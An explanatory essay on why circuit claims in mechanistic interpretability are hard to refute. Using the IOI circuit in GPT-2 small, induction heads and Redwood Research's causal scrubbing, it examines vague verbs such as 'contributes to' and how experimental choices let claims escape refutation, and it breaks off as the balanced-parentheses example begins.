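# Why claims about neural network circuits are hard to refute: vague wording and auxiliary assumptions

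## What is a circuit claim, and how is it tested?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its parts. For language models, this research usually produces a circuit claim, which is the claim that a small set of parts is responsible for one behaviour, with an account of what each part does. Researchers test circuit claims by interfering with the parts and measuring how the output changes, but it is often hard to tell which measurement would have shown the claim to be wrong. The rest of this section outlines the models, the experiments, and a well-known example from 2022 to explain why.

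### Inside a transformer

A transformer, the standard type of language model, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A fixed formula turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

As the model turns text into logits, it keeps a running list of numbers for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so at any point the stream is the sum of the original token's numbers and everything the layers have added so far.

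Two kinds of component, MLPs and attention heads, add to the stream. An MLP is a small conventional network inside each layer that works on one position at a time. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, takes a weighted average of the information at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the positions with large weights.

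Heads and MLPs communicate only by adding to a shared stream, so we can draw the whole model as a graph with these parts as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph that is responsible for some behaviour. A circuit is only the set of parts and connections, separate from the circuit account, which explains what the parts do.

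Saying that parts of a network are "responsible for" a behaviour can mean at least three things. It can mean that removing the parts impairs the behaviour, or that the behaviour survives when everything else is removed. The most ambitious claim, and the one most readers care about, is that the parts carry out a particular algorithm. Evidence for one of these claims is easily taken as evidence for another. Unplugging a radio stops the music, but that doesn't show that the power cable does the tuning. Showing that the parts are sufficient for a behaviour doesn't establish that they carry out a particular algorithm either. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, argue that preserving a behaviour does not single out one circuit, let alone one mechanism, because the result also depends on which kind of circuit the researcher chose to extract.

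### The indirect object account

The example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, which is tiny by present standards. Wang and colleagues studied how it finishes a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

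They proposed that the model does the task in three steps:

1. Identify all the previous names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The circuit they found for this has 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the account |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
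| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from the subject, "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the end of the sentence, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
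| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if a researcher disables the name movers |

Wang and colleagues match the three steps, in order, to the duplicate token, S-inhibition and name mover heads. The fit is loose because step one lists all the names, while the duplicate token heads detect a repetition, which sounds more like the first half of step two.

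The evidence also varies from class to class, and it is good for the name movers. If they copy whatever they attend to, then feeding a name through the matrices that determine a head's output should raise the score of that same name. For all three heads, the name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The duplicate token heads were tested less thoroughly. Two of the three attended strongly to earlier copies of a token even in strings of random tokens, but the third did not. The paper reports that further checks of what these heads compute were left out for lack of time. The account includes almost nothing about the MLPs, although the model can no longer do the task if all those after the first layer are disabled.

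### Ablation and patching on one prompt

The obvious way to test whether a single name mover head matters for the prompt about Mary and John is to remove the head's contribution, which researchers call ablation or knockout. Because a head always outputs something, removing its contribution means replacing its output with another value, and there are several values a researcher could use.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, which is not a neutral change. Later layers may depend on the head's usual output as a kind of constant, in which case zeros also disrupt computations unrelated to names. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.

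Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. This keeps what the sentences have in common and averages out their differences, so the choice of sentences determines what the ablation removes. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still contain the information that a name was repeated, which the circuit is supposed to use. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", and did this separately for each template to keep the grammar fixed.

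Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on one other input. It is a form of activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general treatment of deep learning theory, lists four parts of a patching experiment: a clean input, a corrupted input, a place in the model to patch, and a number that measures the behaviour.

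In the IOI example, the clean input is the sentence above, in which John gives the drink. The corrupted input is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on the corrupted input and saves the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads. The researcher then runs the model on the clean input, replacing those heads' outputs with the saved ones and changing nothing else.

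According to the account, the name movers should now direct attention away from the wrong name, and the results matched this prediction. Wang and colleagues measured how far the score of the indirect object ("Mary") exceeded that of the subject ("John") across their dataset. The average difference was 3.55 before the patch and −3.16 after it. On average, the model now scored "John" higher as the person receiving the drink, even though the prompt still had John giving it. Using further variants of the corrupted sentence, they separated two signals in these heads, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for its position. Position had more than twice the effect of identity.

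Patching can also go in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls copying corrupted values into a clean run "noising", which tests whether a part is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Copying clean values into a corrupted run is "denoising", which tests whether the part is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. If an output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring A alone doesn't fix it while B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, corrupting A alone has no visible effect, because B still produces the output. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy, for example in its backup name mover heads, so a head can contribute to the behaviour and still appear to do nothing in a noising experiment.

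Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that a patch reveals only the parts of the network that process the difference between the two prompts. When Mary and John are swapped, a part that only detects that a name comes next behaves the same in both runs, so patching between them will not reveal it.

### Logit difference, faithfulness and the 87%

The metric is the number that measures the behaviour. For IOI, it is usually the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. On a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 means the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

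Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to other metrics for several reasons. Parts that raise both names' scores equally don't affect it. Each part's contribution to the residual stream also translates into an amount that can be approximately added to the others, which is not true of probabilities. Accuracy is coarser because it doesn't change when a head narrows the gap between the two scores without reversing it. However, the logit difference can rise either because the right answer's score rises or because the wrong answer's score falls, and a patch that simply damages the model may cause the latter.

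Faithfulness uses the metric to judge the circuit as a whole. Wang and colleagues write F(M) for the full model's average logit difference and F(C) for the circuit's, measured with every head outside the circuit mean-ablated. Their measure of faithfulness is the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where smaller is better. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so later work often says that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

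This is evidence that the parts suffice, although the heads did not act entirely alone, because all the MLPs stayed on. The percentage was also measured with only one combination of ablation, metric and sentences, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or method can change the interpretation.

The 87% score is weaker evidence for the algorithm than it looks. Wang and colleagues ran the same measurement on a deliberately naive circuit, which left out the negative and backup heads and had fewer heads of some other kinds. This circuit was about half the size of the one they proposed, and they considered it incomplete, yet it came closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1. They therefore added tests for missing and superfluous parts, and their own circuit failed the hardest test for missing parts. The best support for the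 three-step algorithm comes from the targeted experiments, such as the patch that reversed the model's preference, because those could have turned out differently.

### What would count against it

Philosophers of science call that last property falsifiability. A theory is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. Karl Popper (1934), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, calls the observations a theory rules out its potential falsifiers. His later lecture *Science* (1962) gives two contrasting examples. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly displaced during an eclipse, so the theory would have been refuted if astronomers had seen no displacement. The psychologist Alfred Adler, however, could use feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who pushes a child into the water and a man who jumps in to save the child.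 Popper considered this breadth, which Adler's admirers saw as a strength, to be a weakness because no human behaviour could count against the theory.

The IOI account does better than Adler's theory, but how much better depends on how one reads it. It appears to have made a risky prediction that came true. If the model tells the two names apart by detecting the repeated one, it should do worse when both are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the one that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John gives something away. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead.

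If the three steps are taken literally, step two removes both names, because each occurs twice, and step three has nothing left to output. The model nevertheless favoured "Mary" in about 77% of cases. The experiment supports the account if it is read loosely, as "the model relies on detecting duplicates", but the literal account is false or at least unfinished for these sentences. The paper acknowledges that what happens in these examples is not fully understood.

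Complaints about this looseness predate the IOI work. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) asked researchers for specific hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They criticized pictures meant to show which pixels influence a network's output, and accounts of what single neurons do. They note that many methods for making such pictures gave nearly the same picture after researchers replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, so the pictures can hardly have explained what the network had learned.

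They also showed how to improve a hypothesis in stages. They started with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network), which is untestable because nobody knows what it would mean for the neurons not to be the foundation. A slightly better version predicts that such neurons exist. This is testable, but finding them would reveal little about whether the network uses them. A better version still predicts that ablating them lowers accuracy. The strongest version predicts, for example, that ablating curve-selective neurons lowers accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are, in contrast to a rival hypothesis that patterns spread across many neurons matter more.

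Circuit researchers have adopted part of this advice and routinely intervene on the model. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) say that causal methods more often produce falsifiable hypotheses, though these may be only weakly or moderately falsifiable. They find that many still fall short because an intervention disturbs several behaviours at once, works on one input but fails on a similar one, or leaves several different features that appear to drive the same behaviour.

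A circuit account can escape refutation in two ways. First, its wording can be vague. Popper observed that astrologers made their predictions so vague that they could hardly fail. Similarly, the claim that a head "contributes to" suppressing the repeated name may be compatible with almost any result of ablating it. Second, its defenders can question the assumptions behind the experiment. Popper conceded that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory, because its defenders can always call the results unreliable or add an assumption that explains them away. Suppose someone ablates the S-inhibition heads in a new set of sentences and the model still answers "Mary". A defender can reply, perhaps correctly, that the ablation left the crucial information in place, that the logit difference was the wrong thing to measure, or that the new sentences do not really pose the IOI task.

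## What do phrases such as "contributes to" and "is involved in" commit an author to?

Circuit papers often report that a head "contributes to" a behaviour, "is involved in" it or "plays a role in" it. Read literally, these phrases commit an author to so little that almost no experiment could count against the claim. Readers still tend to take the modest wording as a sign of a careful author.

### Why null results never refute the claim

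Take the sentence "Head 9.9 is involved in indirect object identification", where 9.9 stands for head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero. Whoever writes this has usually run a particular experiment, but the sentence leaves the experiment out. It claims only that some intervention on the head, on some inputs, changes some metric by some amount:

there exist i, X and m such that m(X, i) ≠ m(X)

Here i is an intervention on head 9.9, X is a set of IOI sentences, m(X) is the metric for the untouched model, and m(X, i) is the metric after the intervention.

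One positive result permanently establishes that a head "contributes to" a behavior. To refute the claim, a critic would have to show that the head's effect is exactly zero for every intervention, set of sentences and metric. Suppose the critic mean-ablates the head on 10,000 sentences and the logit difference doesn't change. The author can reply that the head matters when the two names are further apart, that it affects the probability of "Mary" rather than the logit difference, or that its effect appears only after two other heads are removed. Even if the critic tests all three suggestions and finds no effect, the claim isn't refuted, because there are always other combinations to test.

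Popper called statements of this form purely existential and excluded them from empirical science because they cannot be refuted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist", which isn't refuted by failing to see a unicorn in one place, since there may be one somewhere else. The statement puts no limit on where to look. "There is a unicorn in this stable" also asserts that something exists, but anyone can refute it by looking in the stable. A circuit claim becomes refutable in the same way once its author specifies the intervention, the sentences and the metric.

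An author who tells a critic to try other sentences has no failed prediction to explain, because the claim never implied an effect on the sentences the critic tested. This is a different problem from blaming a failed test on the ablation or the dataset.

### Nearly every head has some effect

The claim is also hard to refute because it is nearly always true. Paul Meehl complained of a similar problem in psychology. Almost any two psychological traits correlate at least slightly, which he called the crud factor. A theory that predicts only that two traits are related will therefore pass its test if the sample is large enough, so passing is weak evidence for the theory.

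Transformers have a built-in crud factor. Every head writes to the residual stream, which all later layers read. Before computing the logits, the model rescales the whole stream according to its size, so a change to any part of it shifts all the logits a little. Removing a head would leave the logit difference exactly unchanged only if the head's effects happened to cancel out.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in small models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They removed attention heads one at a time and measured the effect on in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Removing most of the heads that they did not think responsible *raised* their measure of in-context learning. Their explanation is that the model can predict some tokens either normally or by using the earlier text, so when removing a head damages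 normal prediction, the earlier text can improve the predictions more. "Affects in-context learning" was therefore true of most heads, including those that nobody would want in the circuit.

Randomly chosen attention heads are a better standard of comparison. If removing some heads does no more damage than removing the same number at random, the claim that they have an effect is true but uninteresting.

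### What membership in the IOI circuit predicts

Saying that a head "is part of the circuit" tells a reader little about what the head does, as the IOI circuit shows. Wang and colleagues measured what each head sends directly to the output using path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. They replaced each head's direct contribution with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names. The logit difference dropped sharply for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers. It rose for heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, so these heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer. The eight backup heads took over the copying only after the researchers knocked out all the name movers, and that knockout lowered the logit difference by just 5%.

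All of these heads belong to the circuit, but knowing only that a head is a member isn't enough to predict whether ablating it will lower the logit difference, raise it or leave it about the same. The class names help, but not always. Of the eight backup name movers, four closely resembled ordinary name movers before the knockout and two copied both names equally. One mostly attended to the first "John", which is the wrong name, and copied it, and one seemed to copy the second "John".

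Wang and colleagues did check that every head belonged in the circuit, but their test, which they call minimality, is itself existential. A head v passes if, for some set K of other heads in the circuit, removing v once K is already removed makes a real difference to the circuit's performance. With 26 heads in the circuit, each head has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets K. For most heads, they used the rest of the head's class as K, and for the others they chose K more carefully. Removing each head then changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. That minimum is about 0.036, which changes the odds between "Mary" and "John" by less than 4%.

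They listed the set they used for each head, so anyone can repeat the test, and they acknowledged that some heads contribute little. But the test covers only heads already in the circuit, so it doesn't show how many of the other 118 heads in GPT-2 small would also pass if K were chosen as carefully for them.

Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an online guide to standards of evidence, separates two claims that authors often treat as one. "Head 9.9 is in the IOI circuit" needs only evidence that the head affects the output, while "Head 9.9 is a name mover" is a hypothesis about what the head does and needs its own evidence. The second claim is riskier and more useful because it predicts where the head will attend, what it will copy, and whether removing it will raise or lower the logit difference.

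### A ladder from "is active during" to "implements"

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) audit the wording of 186 interpretability claims and sort such claims using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association (does A go with B?), the second is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the highest is the counterfactual (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence for a claim on one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next rung up.

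Their running example is a model that refuses some requests. If a researcher can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about refusal but does not necessarily compute the decision. If altering the activations makes the model refuse, the layer affects refusal under the experiment's conditions. The layer still might not be *the* refusal mechanism, and the same alteration might fail when someone tricks the model in a new way.

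Pearl's ladder has three levels, too few to give each verb in circuit papers its own meaning. The following is one possible finer version for the IOI task, with a definite meaning for each verb and one observation that would refute a claim that uses it.

| Wording | Definite reading | Refuting observation |
|---|---|---|
| "is active during" | The head's attention or output differs between IOI sentences and matched control sentences | No difference between the two |
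| "carries information about" | A simple classifier can tell from the head's output which name was repeated | The classifier does no better than chance on new sentences |
| "affects", "is involved in" | Ablating the head changes the logit difference by more than ablating random heads does | The change is within the range for random heads |
| "contributes to", "promotes" | Ablating the head lowers the logit difference by a stated amount | The logit difference falls by less, stays the same or rises |
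| "is necessary for" | Without the head, the model no longer prefers the right name | The model still prefers it |
| "is sufficient for" | After ablation of everything outside the circuit, the model still prefers the right name | The model no longer prefers it |
| "implements" | The parts carry out a stated step wherever that step applies | An input on which the step gives one result and the parts give another |

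The order is rough, since a part can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Researchers have already made some of these observations. The name movers as a group are not necessary, because the model performed almost as well without them. The sentences in which both names occur twice count against "implements", at least for the literal three-step algorithm.

Role labels need a threshold too. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in another small model, Pythia-160M, a previous token head. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked this label on 150 passages from a large text collection and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Without a rule for how often such a head must attend to the previous token, and in what kind of text, it is hard to say whether this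 result refutes the label.

The word "mechanistic" doesn't reliably place a claim near the top of the ladder. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses of the word. In the narrowest, a mechanistic explanation identifies the causal steps inside the network that lead from input to output. A broader use covers any description of a model's internals, causal or not. The other two uses are cultural and refer either to work by a particular community of researchers or to any interpretability research. An author who writes "We give a mechanistic account of IOI" is making a causal claim if the word has its narrowest sense, but no claim about the network if it has either cultural sense.

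### Rewriting a hedged sentence

To make "Head 9.9 contributes to indirect object identification" refutable, an author has to supply a component, an intervention, a set of inputs, a metric and a threshold:

"Mean-ablating head 9.9 at the final token lowers the average logit difference by at least 0.3 on 1,000 new sentences from the 15 IOI templates."

The threshold of 0.3, about 8% of the model's normal logit difference, is arbitrary and only illustrative. A drop of 0.1 or a rise would refute the sentence.

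The new sentence may well be false. Removing all three name movers at once cost the model only 5% of its logit difference, or about 0.18, because other heads compensated. An author who knows this might prefer a different intervention:

"Replacing only what head 9.9 sends directly to the output, while keeping the outputs of later heads unchanged, lowers the average logit difference on the same sentences by at least 0.3."

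The path patching results make this version much more plausible. Both versions are reasonable readings of "contributes to", and one can be false while the other is true. Readers can't tell from the original wording which one the author meant.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

The history of a well-known claim about induction heads shows how much these choices matter. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared in a text, the head raises the score of "Dursley" at a later "Mrs".

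In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind "the actual majority" of in-context learning in large transformers, and described their evidence as preliminary and indirect. They hedged with "might", but "majority" still commits them to a claim about more than half of in-context learning. They distinguished this from the weaker claim that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning, and rated their evidence for each.

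| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute the majority of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence came mainly from ablations, which they ran only on models with one to six layers. For larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, they relied mostly on timing. Induction heads form during a short period early in training, and in-context learning improves abruptly in the same period. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of loss, and then stayed there.

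Olsson and colleagues could also test the stronger claim. An ordinary one-layer model cannot form induction heads, because they depend on a head in a previous layer, and one-layer models show little in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer was enough to form them. If induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, the modified one-layer models should also improve abruptly at it, and they did. In deeper models, the change made the improvement come earlier. If only part of the improvement had come earlier, that would have been evidence against "majority" but not against "some".

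Even "majority" is imprecise, because it implies that each head has a definite share of the effect. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes in-context learning as a complicated function of which heads are missing, "rather than a sum of their contributions". If one head can compensate for the removal of another, neither has a fixed share. And if removing most other heads raises the score, their shares would have to be negative.

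Ablations in larger models came later. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Their main metric was few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model gave the right answer for a new input after ten worked examples of the task.

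Ablating induction heads lowered accuracy by more than ablating random heads, which at first seemed to support the older claim. But ablating induction heads could also remove some function vector heads, because in most models the top function vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction behaviour. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function vector heads, ablating induction heads in models with more than 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

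When they switched to the 2022 metric, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, the ranking reversed in models with more than 345 million parameters. Removing induction heads now had the larger effect, although the gap narrowed as models grew. They think the choice of metric is the main reason their conclusion differs from earlier ones.

The new ablations do not refute "contributes some", and were never going to. "Majority" is false for few-shot accuracy in the larger models, but the ablations do not refute it on the original metric. Olsson and colleagues had stated openly that they were measuring loss over long texts, not performance on few-shot tasks. The ablations do refute a version that later authors adopted, in which induction heads are the main mechanism of few-shot learning. Readers can now distinguish these claims because the 2022 paper specified its metric.

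Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads behave like induction heads early in training and change later. A defender of the vaguer claim could therefore also argue that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning by turning into function vector heads. The phrase "contributes to" allows this defense because it doesn't specify when the contribution takes place.

### A machine-written account

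Language models can also write hedged accounts of circuits. Haklay and colleagues built an AI agent that runs experiments on the parts of a circuit and explains what each part does. To test whether such a system might be recalling published answers, they asked two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to describe the IOI circuit without running any experiments.

GPT-5's answer is fluent and partly right. It correctly lists 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers, but includes a warning that head indices "can vary slightly across runs and checkpoints". That makes little sense here, because the original account concerns one published set of weights, in which the indices are fixed. The answer also lists 7.6 as an S-inhibition head, although it is not in the circuit, and omits three of the four real ones. It lists 0.1 and 0.10 as previous token heads, with the note "indices depend on run", but they are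 duplicate token heads. According to the answer, head 10.7 lowers the score of the subject, which would help the model, but this head actually lowers the score of the right answer.

The remark about runs makes the mistakes in the indices look harmless, because a reader who finds head 0.1 in the wrong class may suppose that it belonged there in some other run. The remark doesn't excuse the mistake about head 10.7, because GPT-5's answer specifies which name that head suppresses. The answer also omits the indices of some other heads, giving a lack of confidence as the reason. That hedge is perfectly good, because it marks what the answer leaves out without making any of its claims harder to refute.

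Claude's answer was more accurate and included all four S-inhibition heads. But it ended its list of previous token heads with "among others", even though the IOI circuit has exactly two. Because of that phrase, nobody could show the list was wrong by pointing to a head it left out.

Haklay and colleagues got a more concerning result for a different task, when they asked Claude about a published circuit for tracking which object is in which box. Claude said it did not recognize the circuit, yet it often gave a high-level description that broadly agreed with the published one. If a model can guess such a description from the task alone, agreement at that level of detail is poor evidence that anyone has found out how the network works.

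### When a hedge is legitimate

Authors can still hedge to express doubt about a claim. A hedge makes a claim hard to refute only when it leaves open what the claim is. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers might help the model avoid large losses when it makes a mistake. They are unsure, but the idea is definite enough to test, because removing these heads should raise the model's loss on sentences that it gets wrong. "Head 9.9 definitely plays a role in IOI" expresses no doubt, but it is so vague that there is hardly anything to test.

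A vague phrase in an abstract can also be harmless shorthand if the paper reports the intervention, the inputs and the size of the effect. Requiring a threshold too early has a drawback, because researchers who are still exploring may have no good reason to choose 0.3 over 0.1. The vague phrase becomes a problem when others repeat it without those experimental details.

Philosophers who study mechanistic explanation accept that incomplete accounts can be useful. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, discusses models that sketch an explanation but leave crucial details unspecified or "hidden behind filler terms". He also describes models that show how something could work, whether or not it does work that way. His example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's mathematical model of the electrical signal in nerve cells, which was useful long before biologists could explain the signal.

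By that standard, the IOI account is a respectable sketch with some labelled gaps. For example, Wang and colleagues report that the induction heads in their circuit supply a signal about the position of the first "John", which is not what induction heads are known for, and that they did not investigate how the heads produce it. Later researchers therefore know what to look for. If the paper had instead said that "induction heads play a role in tracking position", readers might not have noticed that the filler term "play a role in" covered a gap.

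## What happens when a loose account is restated as an exact hypothesis?

An author can make a claim about one attention head refutable by naming an intervention, a dataset and a metric. A circuit account makes many such claims at once, and it also implies that the parts it doesn't mention don't matter. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, introduced a way to test all of this together and report the result as one number. When Redwood tested the textbook account of induction heads this way, it scored 35%.

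### How causal scrubbing works

The researcher writes the account as a graph. Each node stands for a feature of the input that a person can understand, and the arrows show which features the model uses to compute others. The researcher then matches each node to the part of the model that supposedly computes it.

Redwood Research's toy example is a model that takes in three numbers. According to the account, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether at least one of them passed. The third number and part C play no role.

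If this is right, two kinds of replacement should be harmless. On the input (5, 6, 7), a researcher can replace A's output with its output on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. The researcher can also replace C's output with its output on any input whatever. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the account permits, all in the same run:

1. Choose a reference input at random. Its right answer is the one that will count when scoring the model.
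2. Work backwards from the output. For each part that the account includes, choose another random input on which that part's feature has the same value.
3. For the parts that the account leaves out, choose a random input with no restriction.
4. Treat each input chosen in step 2 as the new reference, and repeat for whatever feeds into that part, until only raw inputs remain.
5. Run the model on this patchwork and record the loss, then average over many reference inputs.

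A part that feeds into several others gets a separate replacement for each route. If the account is right, the patchwork keeps all the information that the model uses, so the loss should hardly change. The score is the share of the loss recovered:

share recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the untouched model, and L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements. L_baseline is the loss when the researcher scrambles whatever the account is meant to explain. A score of 100% means the replacements didn't raise the loss on average, and 0% means they raised it as much as scrambling did. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't a true fraction.

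Causal scrubbing treats any part of the network that an account leaves out as irrelevant and scrambles it, so an author can't avoid making a claim about a part by not mentioning it. But an author can still play safe by claiming that everything matters, because the account then permits no replacements and scores 100%. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) gives the example of an "explanation" that only passes the whole input from node to node, which causal scrubbing always accepts. A score therefore means little unless we know how much the account ruled out.

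### The textbook account of induction heads

Redwood Research studied a small language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Two heads in the second layer looked like induction heads, which continue repeated sequences.

Stating the account exactly requires dividing the head's work into three parts. At the current position, the head computes a query, which represents the information to look for. At each position it can attend to, the head computes a key, which determines how well that position matches the query, and a value, which is the information the head copies if the match is good.

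Suppose a text contains "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". On the textbook account, a previous token head in the first layer has marked the earlier "ley" as coming after "urs". The induction head's query at the second "urs" matches that mark, so the head copies "ley" to the output.

Redwood Research restated this account as three claims. The values depend only on the token at the position being copied, the queries depend only on the current token, and the keys depend only on the information the previous token head carries from the token before. They tested the claims on web text and scored only predictions made after tokens for which repetition usually helps predict what comes next, so the claims did not cover predictions after other tokens.

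The untouched model had a loss of 0.160 on these predictions. When the team gave the induction heads a different text as input, the loss rose to 0.213, leaving a gap of 0.053 for the account to explain. When the team tested the claims separately, the claim about values recovered 90% of the gap, the claim about queries 51% and the claim about keys 79%. Tested together, the claims recovered 35%, for a loss of about 0.194.

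A researcher who had tested only the values could have reported 90% and stopped there. Redwood Research asked some of the people behind the 2022 induction heads paper to guess the combined score, and their guesses were roughly right. They evidently didn't believe the textbook account was complete, but a reader who had only that account couldn't have known how incomplete it was.

### Four refinements

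The team then revised the account four times. All scores are percentages of the 0.053 gap.

| Version | What changed | Values | Queries | Keys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | | 90 | 51 | 79 | 35 |
| 1 | All first-layer heads can pass on information about the current or previous token | 97 | 76 | 86 | 62 |
| 2 | Queries and keys can use the last three tokens | 97 | 87 | 91 | 76 |
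| 3 | Four first-layer heads run untouched when forming queries and keys | 97 | 98 | 97 | 91 |
| 4 | As version 2, but for queries, three of those heads count as attending only to the current token | 97 | 97 | 91 | 86 |

Version 1 came from the observation that many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token. This changes the token's representation predictably, and the induction heads have presumably learned to read the changed representation. Version 2 allows for longer matches. In the Dursley example, "D" and "urs" both match the earlier text, which is better evidence of a repetition than "urs" alone.

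Version 3 dealt with heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token, such as every "Democratic" in a news story. In the first layer, attending to a copy has the same effect as attending to the token itself. But the scrubbing had been giving these heads attention patterns from an unrelated text, so they attended to whatever words were in those positions. The previous token head had a similar problem because it doesn't always attend to the previous token. The team exempted all four heads from scrubbing, and the score rose to 91%.

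They were pleased with the number but not with the account, because version 3 no longer ruled out anything about how those four heads help to form the queries and keys. It implied only that the heads' output matters, which is little more specific than saying that the heads are "involved in" induction.

Version 4 restored a claim to the hypothesis. The team split the output of each of the three copy-seeking heads into two terms: what the output would have been if the head had attended only to the current token, and the remainder. They kept the first term and scrambled the remainder, which reduced performance on the queries only slightly. The combined score fell to 86%, mostly because the previous token head was no longer exempt. The team preferred this account because more experiments could have counted against it.

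The introduction to their detailed write-up gives 89% instead of 86%. That figure comes from a fifth version, described in an appendix, which accounts for the previous token head's unusual behavior around certain quotation marks and short words such as "a" and "to". This version sorts positions into typical and atypical ones and swaps attention patterns only within each group. The team called this clearly somewhat wrong, since the atypical cases differ from one another, but it still raised the figure by three points.

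In every version after the textbook one, the shortfalls of the three separate tests add up to within three points of the combined shortfall, so small errors in the separate claims carry over when the claims form one account. In version 4, for example, the separate shortfalls are 3, 3 and 9, a total of 15, and the combined shortfall is 14.

So the literal textbook account is false for this model. A version of it survives in which the heads still match a repeated pattern and copy what came next, but use more tokens and more of the first layer than the literal one allows.

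### Balanced parentheses

Redwood Research's other test shows a starker trade-off between how specific a hypothesis is and how well it scores. Redwood trained a three-layer transformer, with two attention heads per layer, to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced, as "(())" is and "())(" is not. The model was right on 99.99% of randomly generated strings.

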